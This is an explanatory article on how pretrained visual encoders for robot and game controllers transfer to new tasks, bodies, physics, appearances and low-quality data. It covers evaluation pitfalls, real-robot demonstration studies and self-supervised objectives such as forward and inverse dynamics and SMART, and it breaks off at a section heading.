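# Generalisation of pretrained control representations to unseen tasks, distribution shift and low-quality data

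## What is a pretrained control representation, and what can change after pretraining?

A control representation, or encoder, is the part of a robot controller or game-playing program that turns each raw observation, such as a camera image, into a vector of numbers (features) from which the program chooses its next action. A *pretrained* control representation is one that its developers trained on earlier data, before anyone specified the task it would serve. They then reuse it on that task, hoping to learn faster or from fewer examples than they could with an untrained network. After pretraining, the goal, the robot's body, the physics or just the look of the scene may change. The earlier data may also have been of poor quality.

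Developers want to reuse pretrained representations because training a controller from scratch takes a lot of human work. A controller learns from demonstrations or from rewards, which are numerical scores for its behaviour, and people have to supply both. For *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), human experts used a 3D mouse to steer a simulated robot arm through 130 tasks, 50 times each, producing 6,500 demonstrations for a single benchmark. Rewards may need only a few lines of code, but they are hard to write well. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues ran one learning algorithm on the same ten robot-arm tasks with two sets of reward functions from the benchmark's history. The algorithm reached a success rate of 26.2% with the older set and 73.6% with the newer. *SMART* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) argues that for most real-world control problems, good data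 or reward signals either do not exist or cost too much to obtain.

### States, actions and policies

The simulated bodies in the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) are a convenient source of examples. One of them, the walker, is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane.

The walker's *state* s is its complete physical condition at one instant, described by 18 numbers for positions and velocities. An *action* a is a command to its motors, here six numbers between −1 and 1. The *dynamics* are the physical rule s′ = f(s, a) that gives the next state s′ from the current state and action. An *observation* o is the information about the state that the controller receives, such as a list of joint readings or a rendered image. The *reward* r(s, a) scores each step between 0 and 1, so the total for a 1,000-step episode is between 0 and 1,000. A *policy* π is the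 rule that picks an action from the observation.

Theorists call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single image shows the walker's posture but not its velocity, so the process is then only *partially observable*, and policies usually take in several recent observations.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trying actions and recording what follows. The *offline* form learns only from a fixed set of recorded interactions. Behaviour cloning uses no rewards and trains the policy to predict a demonstrator's actions from the observations paired with them. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve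 Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as maximising the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs, which is ordinary supervised learning.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage, developers pool recorded behaviour from several tasks and train the encoder φ on it. The training signal usually comes from the recordings themselves, for instance from predicting what happens next, so this stage can work without rewards or expert demonstrations. In the second stage, they choose one *downstream task*, attach a small policy network π to the encoder's output, and train it by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning. The encoder turns the image o into features, and the policy turns those features into motor commands, so the action is π(φ(o)).

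During the second stage, the encoder's weights can stay fixed (a *frozen* encoder) or keep changing along with the policy's weights (a *fine-tuned* encoder). Sun and colleagues found that freezing worked in relatively simple environments but failed in harder ones. The natural comparison for both is *training from scratch*, in which the same network starts the second stage with random weights.

The two stages typically use very different amounts of data. Sun and colleagues used 400,000 recorded steps for each pretraining task and 100,000 for the downstream task. *Premier-TACO is a Few-Shot Policy Learner* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used only 20 expert demonstrations for a Control Suite task and five for a robot-arm task in the second stage. With so few examples, the policy has to get nearly all its usable information about the visual scene from the first stage.

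Pooling data across tasks has one technical requirement, that all tasks provide observations in the same format. Images of the same size meet this requirement even if they show different bodies. Action formats differ between bodies, since one may have six motors and another only one. The encoder is therefore the natural part to share, because it processes observations.

### Four kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data an agent was trained on and the situations it meets later. Suppose the pretraining data come from *walker-run*, a task that rewards the walker for staying upright and moving forward fast. (Actual studies pool several tasks; Sun and colleagues used five, including walker-run.) An agent pretrained on these data can meet four quite different kinds of shift.

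The change that looks mildest is a new task for the same body. Here, *walker-walk* is a *held-out task*, meaning that pretraining included no data from it. It rewards a lower forward speed than walker-run, according to the task descriptions in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). Tasks that share a body in the Control Suite have the same dynamics and differ only in their reward functions, according to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026). Whatever the encoder captured about how the legs respond to the motors therefore remains true. But different postures matter, because a good walk passes through different states than a good run.

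*Pendulum-swingup* has a new body, which the suite calls a new *domain*. A pole hangs from a hinge with one motor, which has a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from rest at horizontal. The controller has to swing the pole back and forth to build momentum, and it earns reward only when the pole is within 30 degrees of upright. The state has two dimensions and the action has one, compared with 18 and six for the walker. A policy network that outputs six numbers cannot control this body, so only the encoder can be transferred, and it has never received an image of a pendulum.

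The physics of a task can change while the image stays almost the same. With a heavier torso, the walker accelerates less for the same motor command, but the reward and the rendered image don't change. A controller can't detect the extra weight from a single frame and has to infer it from how the body responds over several steps. This example needs a custom simulation, because the suite's developers ask benchmark users not to modify its bodies (*dm_control*, 2020). *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) similarly treats gravity and friction as a hidden *context* that alters the dynamics but not the reward.

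The last kind of change is a new appearance. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) randomly changed the camera position, the colours of objects and the background. A more recent version, in *StarWM* (2026), plays natural video behind the walker and advances it by one frame per simulation step. The correct motor commands do not change. But the video changes smoothly over time, as a moving body does, so a training method that rewards features for being consistent from one frame to the next may produce features that encode the video.

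*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful test for telling such cases apart. A change is *visual* if it alters the images at the start of the task, and *behavioural* if it alters what an expert would do. The moving background is purely visual, the heavier walker is purely behavioural, and the pendulum is both. Success against one kind of change is weak evidence about another, so an encoder that filters out a distracting video has not been shown to handle added weight. The test does not separate changes in the reward, such as walker-walk, from changes in the dynamics, such as the heavier walker, because both count as purely behavioural.

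Changes after pretraining can be classified by which part of the decision process they affect. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of related environments as a *contextual* Markov decision process, in which a parameter c selects the particular environment. Changing c changes the task if the reward function depends on c, the physics if the dynamics do, and the appearance if the function that produces observations does. A new body fits this scheme badly because it replaces the state and action spaces, which formal treatments commonly hold fixed across tasks.

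### Poor data

A fifth problem can arise without any shift. If the walker-run recordings came from random motor commands, they would show a body that stumbles and falls. An encoder trained on them would have few examples of the states that the downstream policy reaches when it starts to run, even though the task, body, physics and scenery are all the same. The dataset lacks *coverage*, meaning that much of the relevant range of states and actions is missing from it. Data can also be poor in other ways, for example when noise corrupts the actions.

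Recordings vary a good deal in this respect. For their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues took Control Suite data from the training history of reinforcement-learning agents and LIBERO data from human operators. For Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks, they used a scripted controller and added so much random noise that it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

The table sets out which part of the problem each change touches and at which stage it can enter.

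| Change | Example, starting from walker-run | What differs | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | walker-walk | reward | between the two training stages; at deployment if the reward becomes known only then |
| New body | pendulum-swingup | state and action spaces, and with them dynamics, reward and images | between the two training stages |
| New physics | heavier walker | dynamics | between the two training stages, or at deployment |
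| New appearance | moving background | observations | between the two training stages, or at deployment |
| Poor data | random motor commands | the dataset only | in the pretraining data, the downstream data or both |

When a change happens matters as much as what kind of change it is. If the walker gains weight before downstream training, the downstream data show how the heavier body moves, and the policy can adjust. If it gains weight after deployment, no such data exist, and the encoder and policy have to work with the heavier body without retraining.

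### Why small errors compound

A policy's actions determine which states it meets. Even when nothing in its environment has changed, this breaks the usual theoretical assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. An image classifier, by contrast, labels a fixed set of test images, and a mistake on one has no effect on the next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how a cloned policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. At each step, the chance that the policy leaves the expert's path for the first time is at most about ε. It then faces observations that no demonstration contained, and in the worst case every remaining step is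 also a mistake. Because the policy can first leave the path at any of the T steps, and can then make up to T mistakes, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a 1,000-step walker episode and an error rate of one in ten thousand, a classifier would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound for the policy is 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same problem as an inability to recover, since the learner has no information about what the expert would do in unvisited states.

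Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. It runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds these answers to the dataset and retrains. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors. DAgger needs an expert who is available during training to label new states, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

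The quadratic bound is optimistic for robots because it counts each action as right or wrong. That suits button presses, but a predicted motor torque is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own, and the expert is smooth and deterministic, as long as the imitating policy is smooth and deterministic too. The proof covers every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. This is a worst-case result, and it can be avoided with a less simple policy or with expert data that spread widely enough over the possible states. Coverage therefore matters even when every demonstration is good.

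The best-known departure from the simple policy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that in stable systems, fairly short chunks keep the accumulated error bounded however long the task runs. On 90 LIBERO tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured success rates of 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time and 89.2% for policies that used chunks. They attribute part of the gap to reduced compounding of errors. Human demonstrators also pause in ways that a policy cannot copy if it sees only the present observation. A policy that chose a new action at every step from a slightly old observation reached 94.0%. This fits the compounding explanation, because errors have had less time to build up in earlier observations.

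A pretrained encoder is part of this loop. If it maps an unfamiliar image to misleading features, the policy picks a poor action, and the next image is likely to be even less familiar. Low prediction error on recorded data therefore does not guarantee that the controller will work.

### The standard test suites

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite has bodies ranging from a pendulum to a humanoid, often with several tasks for each, so it can test generalisation to both new tasks and new bodies. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated Sawyer arm. Two of its standard splits each hold out five tasks for testing, so they test generalisation to new tasks while the body stays the same.

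LIBERO has 130 manipulation tasks with written instructions, which differ in their objects, layouts and goals. It sets aside 90 short tasks for pretraining and ten long ones for evaluation.

The oldest collection is Atari. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 video games. For pretraining, researchers often use recordings of an agent that was still learning to play, as in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses 50 games. *Meta-World* (2019) points out that the games all differ in appearance, controls and objectives at the same time. This makes it hard to trace a failure to transfer between two games to any one kind of change.

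## How is transfer measured, and what can the measurements hide?

Researchers measure transfer by comparing a pretrained network with a baseline, and the result depends on the baseline they choose. A good score on a new task is not enough to show that pretraining helped, because the same network might have learned the task equally well from random weights.

The Control Suite experiments of Sun and colleagues have most of the parts of a sound test. They use five tasks for pretraining and hold out five others. Three of the held-out tasks, including walker-walk, use bodies seen in pretraining, and two, pendulum-swingup and finger-spin, use new ones. Every method gets the same fixed amount of downstream data. That amount has to be fairly small, because a network trained from scratch may catch up if it has enough data.

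Two of their baselines help measure transfer. The first trains from scratch, which shows whether pretraining helps at all. The second pretrains the network only on recordings of the target task. If an encoder pretrained on other tasks beats the second baseline, it must have gained something from those tasks that the target task's recordings did not supply. The gain may still come from the amount of data, because five tasks usually provide more data than one.

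### Five measures on one example

Suppose an expert scores 800 points on a new task. Researchers train eight policies on a pretrained encoder, changing only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The policies score 0, 40, 440, 480, 480, 520, 600 and 640 in one test episode each, an average of 400. Eight policies trained from scratch all score 320. The researchers then make the body heavier and test again without retraining. The average falls to 280 for the policies with the pretrained encoder and to 256 for those trained from scratch.

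| Measure | Calculation | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-normalised score | average ÷ expert's score | 400/800 = 0.50 | 320/800 = 0.40 |
| Relative improvement over scratch | (pretrained − scratch) ÷ scratch | 80/320 = 25% | – |
| Success rate, with the bar at 400 points | successful episodes ÷ all episodes | 6/8 = 75% | 0/8 = 0% |
| Interquartile mean, normalised | average of the middle half of the runs ÷ expert's score | 480/800 = 0.60 | 320/800 = 0.40 |
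| Zero-shot drop | loss under the shift ÷ original average | 120/400 = 30% | 64/320 = 20% |

Two of the eight pretrained runs failed almost completely, and the interquartile mean discards both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends this measure because a few extreme scores cannot distort it, and pairs it with a plot of the whole score distribution, which would show the two failures. The plot matters for transfer because the cases where pretraining does harm are among the low scores that the interquartile mean discards.

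The success rate depends on the score that counts as success. If the threshold were 300 points, the policies trained from scratch would succeed every time and the pretrained ones still only 75% of the time, which would reverse the ranking.

Relative improvement becomes very large when the baseline is weak. On hopper-hop, where Sun and colleagues' expert scores 200 points, a rise from 10 to 30 is an improvement of 200%, but the 20 points gained are only a tenth of the expert's score. The expert is a trained agent whose score is far below the task's maximum of 1,000, so matching it, for a normalised score of 1, does not necessarily mean mastering the task. Atari researchers usually normalise scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

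The zero-shot drop is hard to interpret without the scores it is calculated from, because a policy that starts with a low score can only drop a little. In the example, the pretrained policies drop more than the others but still score higher afterwards.

### Choices that change the result

Scores fluctuate between the versions of a policy saved during training, which are called checkpoints. Sun and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. The best score always includes some luck, and reporting it favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Agarwal and colleagues found that this decided a comparison on Atari. Published results had put an algorithm called CURL ahead of one called DER, but CURL's scores came from a protocol that used maximum scores. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL.

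The number of seeds matters just as much. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical study would have reported. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score reliably, while most published results used three or five. Interquartile means became stable with fewer runs. Sun and colleagues averaged over three seeds for their main results but used only one for the tasks least like their pretraining tasks, where transfer is most interesting.

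A "transferred" network may also contain new parts. Sun and colleagues' network takes in images and past actions, and uses a component called an action tokenizer to process the actions. When a new body has a different action space, they reset this component to random weights and fine-tune everything else. Good performance on the pendulum therefore shows that the pretrained weights were a useful starting point, but not that the pretrained features already described a pendulum.

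Held-out tasks can also be too similar to the training tasks to test transfer well. Sun and colleagues found that multi-task pretraining mostly beat pretraining on the target task across their five standard held-out tasks. On less similar tasks, such as controlling a swimming fish, pretraining on the target task's own data was generally better. Other researchers now perturb LIBERO's scenes before testing, for much the same reason.

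### One robot task with 12 to 200 demonstrations

Most comparisons use a single amount of downstream data. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) varied the amount on a real robot, an SO-101 arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. Cowling recorded human-operated demonstrations and trained each policy on nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The tests used ten fixed arrangements of the balls and a 30-second limit, for a total of 1,340 scored episodes.

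Two of the four policies, π0.5 and SmolVLA, are vision-language-action models, which build on a pretrained vision-language model and output actions based on images and a written instruction. Both were also pretrained on recordings from other robots, π0.5 on a much larger collection. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no robot pretraining. ACT is a smaller network that predicts 100 actions at a time, and Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into a sequence of actions. Cowling describes these two as trained from scratch, but their image encoders started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The study therefore tests the value of pretraining on robot data, and has no baseline that started from fully random weights.

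| Successes / episodes | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, action module fine-tuned | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demos | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

The number of demonstrations used in a benchmark can change which policy comes out ahead. With 25 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 succeeded two and a half times as often as ACT, a difference far too large to be chance. With 100, ACT led 93% to 75%. ACT's lead is less certain (p = 0.07 at 100 demonstrations and 0.16 at 200), so the results at 100 and 200 demonstrations are better evidence that robot pretraining had no measurable benefit than that it hurt performance.

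Cowling also used joint and camera recordings to measure how far each episode got. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got its gripper onto the ball in 27 of 40 episodes, while ACT, which was also tested on some extra ball arrangements, did so in 6 of 60. With 100 demonstrations, ACT reached the ball in 59 of 60. From 25 demonstrations upwards, π0.5 reached it in 37 or 38 of every 40 episodes but carried it in only 28 to 31. With few demonstrations, pretraining mostly supplied the ability to reach the ball. ACT gained the same ability from more demonstrations, while π0.5 continued to lose its grip on the ball.

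Success rates also hid a failure to start moving, which had little to do with skill. SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position in 94 of 200 episodes, and Diffusion Policy, trained on the original recordings, froze in 106 of 110. The human operator had typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and the policy had probably learned to stay still at the start. After Cowling cut the waiting period from the demonstrations, Diffusion Policy froze in only 15 of 150 episodes. Freezing also explains SmolVLA's apparent decline beyond 50 demonstrations. Among the episodes in which its arm moved, success held steady at 66%, 61% and 71% for the three largest datasets.

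When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 for a robot arm, which weights were trained mattered more than the amount of data. Cowling first tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.07% of the model. This succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes, a result that alone would have suggested π0.5 does not transfer to the arm. Training the whole module that produces actions, with the vision-language model frozen, succeeded in 130 of 200. The poor LoRA result may not be due to LoRA itself, since a tenfold higher learning rate raised one LoRA model from 0 to 5 successes in ten.

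The results for the largest datasets have a serious confound. Each policy trained for the same number of steps at every data size, so it made fewer passes over larger datasets. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 trained on each frame about twice and ACT about eight times. The plateau of π0.5 may be a real ceiling or just the result of too little training. The room was also darker during the π0.5 tests than during the ACT tests, which if anything put π0.5 at a disadvantage. The experiment used only one task and one arm, and the test positions were inside the area that the demonstrations covered.

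Cowling also repeated some tests, giving 12 pairs of runs in which the same trained policy faced the same ten ball arrangements. The number of successes differed by an average of two within each pair, and a third of the arrangements changed outcome between runs. Two policies tested on ten episodes each have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many published robot comparisons rely on smaller differences.

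### Predicting transfer without running the policy

Because robot trials are slow and noisy, researchers would like to predict their results from quicker measures, such as performance in simulation. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested five pretrained visual encoders in simulation and on three real robots. Scores on CortexBench, an existing simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with real success. Every encoder scored 100% on the benchmark's drawer-opening task, but scores on the real drawer ranged from 27% to 67%.

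The researchers then built simulations that matched the real experiments in camera placement and number of demonstrations, and used the last checkpoint instead of the best one. The correlation rose to 0.895. This correlation pools encoders and tasks, so part of it reflects some tasks being easier than others in both simulation and reality. It is weaker evidence that simulation can rank encoders on a given task. For example, two encoders that both lifted a bottle 77% of the time in simulation succeeded 63% and 43% of the time in reality.

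In that comparison, the real-robot policies had learned from real demonstrations. Policies trained in simulation and moved directly to the robot mostly failed. With all five encoders, success at lifting the bottle fell from at least 70% to zero. The exception was navigation to a place shown in a photograph, which the policies had learned by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned buildings. The best encoder reached 90% on that task, but in only ten real episodes. Simulation results can therefore predict which encoder will do well on the robot, even when the policies trained in simulation don't work on it.

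Validation loss, the prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training, is even easier to measure. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared it with success in 930 of the ball-and-basket episodes. To put the four policies on one scale, he measured the error of the actions they output. For each policy, lower error went with higher success, but only because both improve with more demonstrations. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, lower error did not predict higher success.

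At 200 demonstrations, ranking the policies by prediction error nearly reversed their ranking by success. The version of Diffusion Policy that almost never moved had the lowest error. This is partly an artefact, because the error covers 24 future actions for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and distant actions are harder to predict. But error on held-out demonstrations also cannot reveal a frozen arm, because the human always moved eventually. Among episodes in which SmolVLA's arm did start moving, its error predicted success well (a rank correlation of −0.81). *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports a similar failure on a dexterous robot hand, where the best validation loss had almost no correlation with success at inserting an object after picking it up (r = 0.08).

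Even a real success rate can fail to show how much further training will improve a pretrained policy. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, and another always succeeds from one and never from the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of nearly 100%, while the second stays at 50%. The first policy has more *coverage* (here a property of the policy, not of a dataset), so later training has successes to learn from in both positions.

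They found that pass@1 and coverage diverge as pretraining continues. Late in training, policies succeeded more reliably from easy starts but lost their occasional successes from hard ones. They then compared early and late checkpoints with similar pass@1, training both further by reinforcement learning or on new demonstrations. The early checkpoints, which had more coverage, performed better after this further training. On a simulated threading task, for example, retraining on a policy's own successful attempts gave a success rate of 37.1% from the early checkpoint and 32.1% from the late one.

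Measuring pass@k takes even more robot time than measuring success, so they also devised an offline substitute. For each held-out observation, it samples many actions and measures each one's error as its distance from the demonstrator's action. The errors of the best samples indicate coverage, and those of the worst indicate reliability. The method picks the checkpoint that scores highest on the weaker of these two measures. In a real block-pushing task, it chose epoch 46 of 200, which beat the final checkpoint by 10% on single attempts and 20% on five attempts, over 20 starting positions.

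This is compatible with Cowling's result, because the method compares checkpoints within one training run and uses the whole spread of errors, whereas Cowling used the average. It still misses situations that no demonstration contains. Sun, Simchowitz and Song also warn that coverage does not rank all checkpoints. A very early checkpoint with low pass@1 may do better or worse than others, depending on the task and on how much further training it gets.

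All these predictors need a trained policy. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, evaluate the encoder alone. They freeze it and train a single linear layer to predict the simulator's true state from the encoder's features: the position, orientation, size and material of each object, the lighting, and the pose of the robot. An encoder's score is its average accuracy on these quantities relative to the other encoders in the comparison.

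Across nine encoders and four simulated settings, this score had an average correlation of 0.753 with the success of policies trained on the encoders. The best alternative, training and testing policies on five demonstrations per task, had a correlation of 0.347, and object segmentation accuracy had one of −0.042. To measure how serious the ranking errors were, Dong and colleagues found the largest gap in success rate between each encoder and any other that the score had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps averaged 3.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for segmentation. The score also correlated with success for fine-tuned encoders in Meta-World and, in a test of five encoders on two tasks, on a real arm.

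Each of these correlations rests on nine encoders or fewer, and the method needs a simulator that resembles the target task. The score is relative, so it can identify the best encoder in a set without showing that any is good enough. A further experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that the link is more than a coincidence. When they fine-tuned five encoders to predict the state while learning the Meta-World tasks, success rates rose for all five, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

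## What do the pretraining objectives teach a representation to keep?

An encoder keeps the information that lowers its training loss and can discard the rest. The pretraining loss, called the *objective*, therefore largely determines which facts about a scene a later policy can use, especially if the encoder stays frozen. Four kinds of objective do not require rewards.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it predicts |
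|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | features of the current observation, and the action | features of the next observation |
| Inverse dynamics | features of two successive observations | the action taken between them |
| Masked action prediction | a longer recording with some parts hidden | the hidden actions |
| Contrastive prediction | current features, the next few actions and several candidate futures | which candidate is the real future |

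Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared objectives like these in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They used a small video game called catcher, in which the player moves a paddle left and right to catch falling fruit. A good policy needs the positions of both the paddle and the fruit, but its actions affect only the paddle.

### Predicting the next features

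In forward dynamics, the encoder φ turns two successive observations into features zₜ and zₜ₊₁, and a second network g predicts zₜ₊₁ from zₜ and the action aₜ. The loss is the squared distance between g(zₜ, aₜ) and zₜ₊₁. Because the encoder also produces the target, the loss can be zero even when the features contain no information. This happens if the encoder turns every observation into the same vector, which g can then predict perfectly.

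Researchers call this failure *representation collapse*. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the usual remedies, which are to freeze an encoder pretrained elsewhere, add a penalty that forces the features to spread out, or compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

Rakelly and colleagues analyse a version of forward prediction that rules out collapse from the start. It maximises *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

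I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) = H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ)

H measures uncertainty. H(Zₜ₊₁) is large when the features vary a lot between situations, and H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ) is small when the current features and action predict the next features well. Features that are the same in every situation score zero.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that features that maximise this quantity are *sufficient* for every reward that depends on the state, meaning that if two states have the same features, each action has the same best achievable long-run reward in both. The proof assumes that the data reach every state, that the encoder receives the full state and that training finds a true maximum. The paper does not show how many examples a policy needs to learn from such features.

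This generality has a drawback, because the encoder has to keep all predictable information, whether or not it is useful. It can drop visual noise that changes independently from frame to frame, but it has to keep a video that plays smoothly in the background, because that video is predictable.

The guarantee also depends on including the action, but several popular methods predict future features from current features alone. To test the effect of leaving out the action, Rakelly and colleagues replaced the paddle with a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit and that a single action can open or close. When the recorded actions are random, the gripper's current state doesn't help predict its next state, so training without actions gives the encoder no incentive to represent it. A decoder trained on the resulting features predicted the gripper's state at about chance level. The best the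 agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

### Recovering the action

Inverse dynamics prevents the collapse to constant features that forward prediction allows, and it needs no extra mechanism to do so. With constant features, a network can only guess the average action, so it needs features that contain some information to do better. Ivashkov and colleagues train on the forward loss plus a weighted inverse loss, which is their only safeguard against collapse.

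In a toy world where each action moves a dot across a white image, two of the 64 feature dimensions carried nearly all the variation, and these formed a slightly distorted map of the dot's position. When the actions moved two dots independently, the number of important dimensions rose to four. When a single action moved both dots together, it was two. It was also two when the second dot moved at random, because the encoder had dropped the dot that the actions did not control.

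An inverse-dynamics encoder can ignore objects the agent does not control. That is ideal if the object is a distraction, but in the game catcher it is the fruit the agent has to catch. Rakelly and colleagues pretrained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the features. With the inverse-dynamics encoder, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score, and a decoder could not locate the fruit precisely. Randomly placed coloured circles in the background made the failure worse. In every version of the game, the forward encoder did at least as well as learning features from the reward alone.

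Adding immediate reward prediction does not fix the inverse dynamics objective. Rakelly and colleagues prove this with a small example in which two states give the same immediate reward but require different actions to reach a later reward.

Training on inverse dynamics can even merge states that the agent does control. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives an example that can be pictured as six rooms in a ring, where one action moves to the next room and the other to the previous one. Suppose the encoder gives opposite rooms the same features, merging rooms 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. The features before and after each move still identify the action, so the inverse loss is zero. But the quickest way to room 1 is backward from room 3 and forward from room 6, and a policy using these features cannot tell those two rooms apart.

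A squared-error forward loss does not separate the rooms, because the merged features also predict their own successors perfectly. The mutual-information version separates them because, if all six rooms are equally likely, six distinct codes score log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and three merged codes score only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

The paper's own remedy is *multi-step* inverse dynamics, which predicts the first action on a path from two observations several steps apart. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) finds flaws in this method too, and the ring shows how it can fail. Features that merge opposite rooms give the distance the agent has moved only up to a multiple of three rooms. If the network also receives the number of steps, it can work out whether that distance is odd or even. Together these determine the distance around the ring, so separating opposite rooms still wouldn't improve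 the network's predictions.

### How SMART combines three losses

SMART, the method of Sun and colleagues, trains one network on forward dynamics, inverse dynamics and masked actions together. Its input is a recorded sequence of alternating observations and actions (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, ...), with a context length L of 30 steps. A small convolutional network g, the observation tokenizer, turns each image into a vector of 256 numbers, and the action tokenizer does the same for each action. A transformer, a network in which each element of a sequence can use information from the others, then processes these vectors. It normally has a *causal mask*, which limits each element to itself and earlier ones. Its outputs are the features φ(oₜ) and φ(aₜ).

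The *forward loss* compares a predicted next observation with a target:

forward loss = MSE( f₁(φ(oₜ), φ(aₜ)), ḡ(oₜ₊₁) )

MSE is the mean squared error and f₁ is a single linear layer. The target comes from ḡ, a *momentum* copy of the tokenizer. After each update, every weight of the copy becomes τ times its old value plus (1 − τ) times the current value of the matching tokenizer weight, so the copy changes slowly. Training never adjusts the target directly to fit the prediction, which keeps the process stable.

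The *inverse loss* recovers the action between two observations:

inverse loss = MSE( f₂(φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊₁)), aₜ )

The action aₜ comes before oₜ₊₁ in the sequence, so the network could copy it. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding aₜ from oₜ₊₁ when they compute this loss.

They call the remaining loss *random masked hindsight control*. It replaces k randomly chosen actions and k′ observations with a fixed placeholder and lifts the causal mask, so that the network can use later observations to work out the hidden actions:

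masked loss = sum over the hidden actions aᵢ of MSE( f₃(φ*(h)ᵢ), aᵢ )

Here h is the sequence with its gaps, and φ*(h)ᵢ is the transformer's output at position i when it runs without the causal mask. The last action is excluded because no later observation shows its effect. The overall objective is the unweighted sum of the three losses.

The number of hidden actions and observations grows during training, because recovering every action at once is too hard at the start. After each pass through the data, the number of hidden actions, k, rises in proportion to the share of training completed, up to L. The number of hidden observations, k′, rises in the same way to L/2. With L = 30 and ten passes, 3 actions and 1 observation are hidden in the first pass, and 30 actions and 15 observations in the last.

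The limit of L/2 is a compromise. If all the observations were visible, the network could infer each action from the frames next to it and would learn nothing about longer time spans. If nearly all were hidden, many different paths would connect the visible ones, and the right actions would be ambiguous.

The guarantee for forward information does not apply to the sum of these losses. SMART's forward target is the output of a tokenizer that is also being trained, so a tokenizer that ignores the fruit in catcher would produce targets without the fruit. In recordings of random play, the fruit doesn't help to recover actions either. All three losses could therefore reach their minimum with the fruit missing from the features.

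#### Why SMART leaves out the reward

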